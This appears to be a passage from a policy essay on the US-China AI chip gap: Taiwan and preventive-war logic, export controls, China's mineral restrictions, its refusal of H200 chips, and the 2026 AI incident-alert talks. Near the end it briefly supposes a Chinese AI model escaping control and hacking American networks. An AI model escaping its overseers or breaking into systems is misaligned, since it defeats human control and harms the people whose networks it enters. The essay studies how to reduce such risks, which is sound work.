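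The Arizona factories could tempt Beijing to act early, because a cutoff would do less damage once they supply more of the chips the United States needs. In the example, a two-year cutoff today would deprive the United States of 180 units, compared with 140 if it kept 30% of its supply. If Beijing expects Arizona to reach that level by 2030, waiting until then would reduce the US loss by 40 units. TSMC announces its production targets, so Chinese planners can anticipate this. But Beijing would lose this advantage gradually, and in formal models of preventive war, gradual losses are much less likely to start a war than sudden ones. Depriving the United States of an extra 40 units is also a weak reason to start a war that could become nuclear.

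American chip factories could also make Taiwan less safe by weakening the part of the silicon shield that depends on America's need for Taiwanese chips. A president who could get enough chips from Arizona would have less reason to fight for the island. Beijing would then have less to gain from cutting off the chip supply, but also less reason to fear American intervention if it invaded for political reasons.

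### The case that an American lead protects Taiwan

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that export controls make a war over Taiwan less likely. He thinks China holds back from attacking mainly because it might lose. China can outproduce the United States, so American forces would have to win a short, limited war through better technology. A large American lead in AI leaves Chinese leaders unsure what those forces could do, perhaps with coordinated drones or large-scale hacking, which gives them another reason to wait. Smith therefore thinks that selling H200 chips to China makes a world war slightly more likely.

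He and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe different effects of the same lead. The lead lowers China's chance of winning a war today if it already helps American forces, but it also gives China a reason to fight sooner if China expects the lead to grow and its own chance of winning to fall.

The formula from Fearon's theory of preventive war shows how the two effects work against each other. In the earlier example, a declining state attacked because its chance of winning would fall from 40% to 10%. If its rival's technology had already cut its chance of winning today to 25%, fighting would be worth only 0.5 and waiting up to 1, so the declining state would wait, even though its chance would still fall to 10%.

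By this reasoning, the most dangerous lead is one that frightens Beijing about the future but doesn't yet help much in a war. Smith concedes that how armies will use large language models is unclear. If the models become useful mainly after several more years of development, Beijing could see those years as its last good chance to move on Taiwan.

Smith hopes that deterrence will prevent an attack on Taiwan for 5 or 10 years, during which a less aggressive leader might replace Xi or China's aging population might become less willing to go to war. This is a good plan if Chinese leaders also expect time to help them, as they might if they think their chip factories will catch up in the mid-2030s. But if they expect superintelligence before then, they would most fear the delay that Smith wants.

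### What intelligence agencies and forecasters expect

In their annual threat assessment of March 18, 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that Beijing isn't planning an invasion of Taiwan for 2027 and hasn't set a date for unification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). They also stated that Chinese officials recognize that an amphibious invasion would be "extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure". Xi ordered the military to be ready for an invasion by 2027, and the assessment contradicts a common reading of that order as a decision to attack.

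The agencies expect Beijing to weigh the readiness of its forces, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene. In discussing Taiwan, they don't list chips or AI among the reasons for an attack, though they mention semiconductors as something a war would disrupt. The closest thing to a technological motive is Beijing's view that the United States is using Taiwan to undermine China's rise, a complaint that could cover chip controls but is much broader.

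This is limited evidence that chips are not a leading motive today. The National Interest (2026) criticizes the assessment for hedging on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. The assessment's firmest judgments are about invasion, but China could also disrupt the chip supply with a blockade or inspections. The assessment also covers only current plans, which Chinese leaders could change if they became convinced that superintelligence was near.

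Hioe (2026) notes that the assessment contradicted President Lai Ching-te's view and so helped the opposition accuse his party of exaggerating the Chinese threat to win elections. Hioe also worries that Beijing may make a show of force in 2027 to avoid looking weak, which could lead to an uncontrolled conflict even if nobody planned an invasion.

Longer-range forecasts are less reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a double-digit chance of an invasion within a decade. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, and 30% is about 3.5% a year. These forecasts cover invasion for any motive, so they don't isolate the chip gap's contribution.

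The chip gap's effect on the risk of an attack could be important but impossible to detect in such forecasts. Suppose the chance of an attack would be 2% a year without the gap and 2.5% with it. Over the four years to the end of 2030, the gap would raise the total chance from about 8% to about 10%. Two extra percentage points would be a serious increase in the risk of a war on this scale, but forecasters disagree with each other by far more than that.

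## What Washington and Beijing have said and done since 2022

Since 2022, Washington has approved chip sales to China, Beijing has turned many of the chips away, and in September 2026 the two agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. These actions are a more direct test than any forecast of whether the chip gap creates a strong incentive to act first. If it does, Washington should be pooling its chips for a dash, and Beijing should be buying every chip it can get or trying to cripple American projects, but neither government is doing so publicly.

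### The American case for a lasting lead

In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* how access to chips could lead to lasting power. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have enough chips by then. If China also had enough, both countries would have such AI; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while. Since AI can help build smarter AI, he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

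Amodei doubted that parity in AI would be stable. He feared it would end in Chinese dominance, because China has the larger industrial base and could put more talent and money into military uses of AI. He also argued that DeepSeek's cheap models had not made chips matter less, because when a new method halves the cost of training, companies spend the savings on a smarter model. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The smuggling alleged in the four federal cases since then totals $974 million.

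He did not ask the government to run a dash, and he wrote that China should share in the medical and scientific benefits. Still, a Chinese official could read in his essay that the head of a leading American laboratory hoped only one side would have the most powerful AI.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). It wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data center companies, and a top-priority military rating that would put their orders ahead of other customers'. Congress has not publicly created such a program.

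Officials have used similar language since. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that neither country "can take the risk that the other one will develop a decisive advantage". They also quote Vice President Vance's promise in Paris in 2025 to "close pathways to adversaries" seeking threatening AI capabilities. According to CSIS, strategic planners believe that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty".

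In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, the nearest thing so far to a Manhattan Project. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the original project. But the mission's purpose is to speed up science by training AI on federal research data, and it leaves the race to AGI to private companies.

### Has anyone promised to spend the lead on safety?

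Supporters of a large lead reply that it gives the leader more time. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and then use its strong position to build an international safety regime. In the formal models, too, a leader with time to spare can reduce the risk of catastrophe, but only if it uses that time.

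No government or leading laboratory appears to have made a binding public promise to slow down. A useful promise would specify what triggers the slowdown, such as AI taking over most AI research, and how long it would last. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a somewhat similar promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. That promise applies when OpenAI is behind, but the argument for a lead depends on the leader promising to slow down.

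Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks slowing down would help China catch up, according to *Bessent*, an Associated Press report (Sedensky 2026). By that reasoning, the United States should not slow down however large its lead is. Rendall and colleagues add that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

American companies also can't easily use a national lead to slow down on their own. If one paused for six months, its American rivals could overtake it, even if every Chinese company was still a year behind. The pause would have to cover all of them, which would take a law or an agreement. So export controls can produce the lead, but they don't make anyone use it cautiously. In 2017 Amodei himself warned that a US-China race "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", as Paul Triolo recalls in The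 Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025).

### Why Washington sells chips to its rival

The Trump administration agreed to license sales of the H20 chip to China in July 2025 and the H200 that December, though a government preparing a dash would want to keep advanced chips at home. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the second decision "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). Washington has not pooled the country's chips either, and hundreds of billions of dollars are going into data centers for competing companies. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

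One explanation is that officials don't believe in a decisive lead. Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that chip policy depends largely on whether AI is accelerating toward superintelligence or heading for a plateau. If it is accelerating, they want controls on every layer of the chip supply chain, as tight as Washington can enforce. Brookings agreed that policy depends on this question, but argued in February 2026 that progress had leveled off, so under strict controls American firms would lose the top end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese chips. An official who already held that view in December 2025 would have seen little danger in selling the H200. AI progress has since accelerated, so by Brookings's own reasoning the case for tight controls is now stronger.

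Commercial pressure would explain the same decision even if the government had no view about superintelligence. Nvidia wanted the sales, and the government takes a 25% share. The conditions on the H200 put American buyers first and cap China's purchases, which looks like an attempt to earn money while keeping some lead.

A third possibility is that the dash is already happening and doesn't need an order from the state. Companies are racing toward AGI for profit, and the administration is helping by removing regulation. This explanation fits the spending best. It is also a problem for Beijing, because breakout time starts with a decision to commit everything, and here there may never be one. Chinese analysts would see much the same construction sites and product launches whether the companies were years or months from superintelligence. But a race between companies leaves US chips divided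 among them, so China would lag much less if it pooled its own.

All three explanations are probably partly true. Commercial pressure explains the H200, private competition explains the data centers, and disbelief would explain why few officials saw a conflict between the two. But Washington has also tightened its controls. Its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the threats to the détente. A single rule can't show whether officials now take superintelligence more seriously.

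### What Chinese leaders say about AGI

China's official plans give AI a high priority but put far more weight on using it than on reaching superintelligence. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's 24 top leaders, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI should be strongly oriented toward applications. That August, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set a target of over 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence by 2030 would be unlikely to make adoption rates its main goal for that year, although a public plan may not include everything its authors expect.

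Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. If Alibaba and its rivals pursue that goal, China could also end up in a race its leaders never ordered.

Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is racing. Rendall and colleagues think that, at least in public, China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many in the technology industry. Sullivan and Feldman write that China is racing at full speed. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick find the views of China's leaders hard to gauge, and note that Chinese researchers are also trying routes to advanced AI that don't rely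 on language models, such as "brain-inspired" designs. Triolo thinks officials in Beijing know of the American idea that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage but probably haven't thought through its implications.

China does have some of the institutions and infrastructure it would need for a rapid AI push. According to CSIS, the Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023. Its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also leads the group that directs money to chip technologies China lacks. In 2022, China launched a national network to pool computing power, with a 2025 target of 300 exaflops, or 300 quintillion operations a second. By CSIS's conversion, that equals about 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a thirtieth of what five American AI companies had at the end of 2024. China intended to put 60% of this capacity in a few regional hubs.

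This looks like latency, with the means of central control in place and no sign of a decision to use them. But CSIS warns against reading much into the visible numbers. It suspects that the network's modest target may be meant to mislead, and suggests that China could hide large clusters at sites that use a lot of power, such as aluminum smelters. The United States might then learn of a major advance one to two years late, and the lack of a visible race would be weak evidence that China isn't racing.

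### Minerals, money and copying

China has retaliated most forcefully by restricting exports of minerals that foreign manufacturers need. The table lists China's main steps beside the Western measures that came before them.

| Western measure | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first US controls on AI chips | May 2023: operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying memory chips from America's Micron |
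| June 2023: the Netherlands announces limits on exports of chipmaking machines | July 2023: exporters need licenses for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use |
| December 2, 2024: US controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines | December 3, 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025: Trump's worldwide tariffs | April 2025: exporters need licenses for seven rare earths |
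| September 2025: US extends its trade blacklist to companies that listed firms own by half or more | October 2025: much wider rare-earth controls, covering some goods made abroad |

China's December 2024 ban has the clearest link to chips, since it came a day after the American rules. China imposed the April 2025 rare-earth controls in response to tariffs, according to BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026).

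In the truce that followed in November 2025, Beijing agreed to suspend its newest controls and drop its investigations of American chip companies, Fortune (2025) reports. It also agreed to issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presented this as the effective end of China's mineral controls, but in May 2026 yttrium and scandium, which are used in defense, aerospace and chipmaking, were still scarce. Washington announced a new Chinese promise to address the shortages, but S&P Global (2026) found no mention of a rare-earth deal in Beijing's follow-up statements.

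Beijing is using these minerals to bargain. It restricts them after an American or allied measure and relaxes the restrictions, at least partly, in exchange for concessions. A government set on preventing American superintelligence would try to slow American AI whatever Washington offered. Mineral restrictions could also serve that purpose, since a long cutoff of minerals for chipmaking would hurt American AI with far less danger than an attack on a data center. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see the rare-earth controls as a sign of growing willingness to escalate, and add that this leverage may shrink with time. That gives Beijing another advantage it might want to use before losing it, but so far Beijing has used it mostly to get relief from tariffs and trade restrictions.

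China has also spent heavily to replace foreign chips. In May 2024 the state set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Chinese companies have a large stockpile of high-bandwidth memory and have been buying chipmaking machines. They spent about $50 billion on the machines in 2024, more than companies in any other country. The machines will keep producing chips even if Washington tightens the rules again.

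China also gains from copying and espionage. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI data centers. The verdict included economic espionage, meaning he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A month later Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusation did not extend to the Chinese state. A weaker competitor would try theft and copying whether or not it feared superintelligence, because both are cheap and useful.

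There appears to be no publicly documented case of China sabotaging an American AI project. Covert sabotage could go unnoticed or unreported, so this is stronger evidence against open attacks than against covert ones. The closest case is Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that the group had hidden inside the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies so that it could disrupt them in a crisis or war. The agencies didn't connect this access to AI, but it could be used against data centers, which need power and communications.

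### Why China turned American chips away

In July 2025, just after Washington agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. When Trump allowed the H200, Beijing approved some imports but limited them to protect its push for self-reliance. According to Brookings, no H200s had arrived by late February 2026, partly because American security reviews were still under way.

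This is the strongest evidence in either country's conduct against the argument that the chip gap will push Beijing to act first. A government that expected to fall permanently behind within a few years would have reason to buy all the chips it could. If compute doubles every seven months, purchases that raised China's usable compute by half would have cut its lag by about four months, whatever the size of the gap. That could decide a close race, and buying chips is much safer than attacking Taiwan.

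There are other explanations for the refusal, and some are compatible with real fear:

- Beijing may be protecting Huawei. Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so H200s wouldn't cost it many orders today. But developers who stay with Nvidia's software do nothing to improve Huawei's.
- Officials may distrust the chips. Nvidia denies that its products contain a remote "kill switch", but members of Congress want exported chips to be trackable, and a chip that Washington could locate or disable would be a poor foundation for a dash.
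- Refusal may be a bargaining tactic. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, and within five months Washington was offering a much more powerful chip. That may be a coincidence, but Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that waiting pays.
- Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, so turning them away at home cost less than it seems.
- Beijing may fear permanent inferiority but expect the decisive years to come after the mid-2030s, when its own factories might have caught up. In that case, dependence on Nvidia is the greater danger.

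The last explanation seems the most plausible one to combine with the others, because it also accounts for the chipmaking machines and the state fund. It implies that Chinese leaders take the gap seriously but don't feel they face a deadline. In the theory of preventive war, a deadline, or at least a sudden drop in power, is very important.

The renting explanation can be tested after February 2027, when the new license requirement starts to apply to existing data centers. If Beijing still refuses H200s after Chinese companies lose much of that rented capacity, it will be harder to argue that Beijing fears losing a short race.

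Chinese public opinion, as far as state media reflect it, shows little of that fear. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators said in July 2026 that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that further curbs would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. State media have every reason to sound confident, but leaders who believed these claims would not see their country as declining and so would have no preventive motive.

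### The talks of 2026

The AI talks grew out of trade diplomacy. Trump visited Beijing in May, and the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the newly announced channels for dialogue were. On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chip export controls are the trade restrictions that matter most to AI, but the negotiators kept them out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

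Xi then made a state visit to Washington. According to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that AI should stay "always under human control" and that the two countries could work together to prevent its misuse. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next round by November, and to create a channel for reporting incidents.

The two governments use different terms for AI when describing their agreement. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes alongside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) does too.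 The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name is not evidence that either government expects superintelligence in the strict sense.

Bessent said in November that the dialogue should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

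Xi again promoted AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit, despite the new chip curbs and the Nvidia scandal (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). On November 19, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he didn't define it. Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness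 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

An incident channel could help if a government mistook an accident for an attack, which is one situation that worries analysts. If a Chinese model escaped control and broke into American networks, a prompt call might prevent retaliation. But nothing the two sides have made public requires either to reveal a dash for superintelligence, or limits what the winner could do with it. The commitment problem is about those two issues, so the talks have barely addressed it.

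The talks count against Triolo's 2025 prediction that the controls would keep blocking progress on AI safety between the two countries, though a hotline is much less than the international safety regime he had in mind. Anthropic, by contrast, expected China to engage more when the American lead was large. The talks are consistent with that, but Beijing also wanted lower tariffs and a longer trade truce, and it had already discussed AI risks with the Biden administration in Geneva in 2024.

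### What this conduct can't reveal

Nobody outside the two governments knows what their leaders privately expect from superintelligence, and most of the actions above have several possible motives. Beliefs can also change before anyone outside notices. For example, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, says the real reason for the 2022 controls was that officials on the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Sullivan had hinted at this in a speech that autumn, but most people learned of it from the rule. ChatGPT, which brought the same idea to the public, came out almost eight weeks after the rule.

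Beijing could change its mind just as fast. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think faster progress in American laboratories, continued controls and escalating rhetoric could force Chinese leaders to reassess. They might then take chips from private companies for a single project, or stop Chinese laboratories from publishing their models. They could probably hide a diversion of chips for months. A sudden rush to buy H200s would be harder to hide, at least from Washington, because every legal sale needs an American license.
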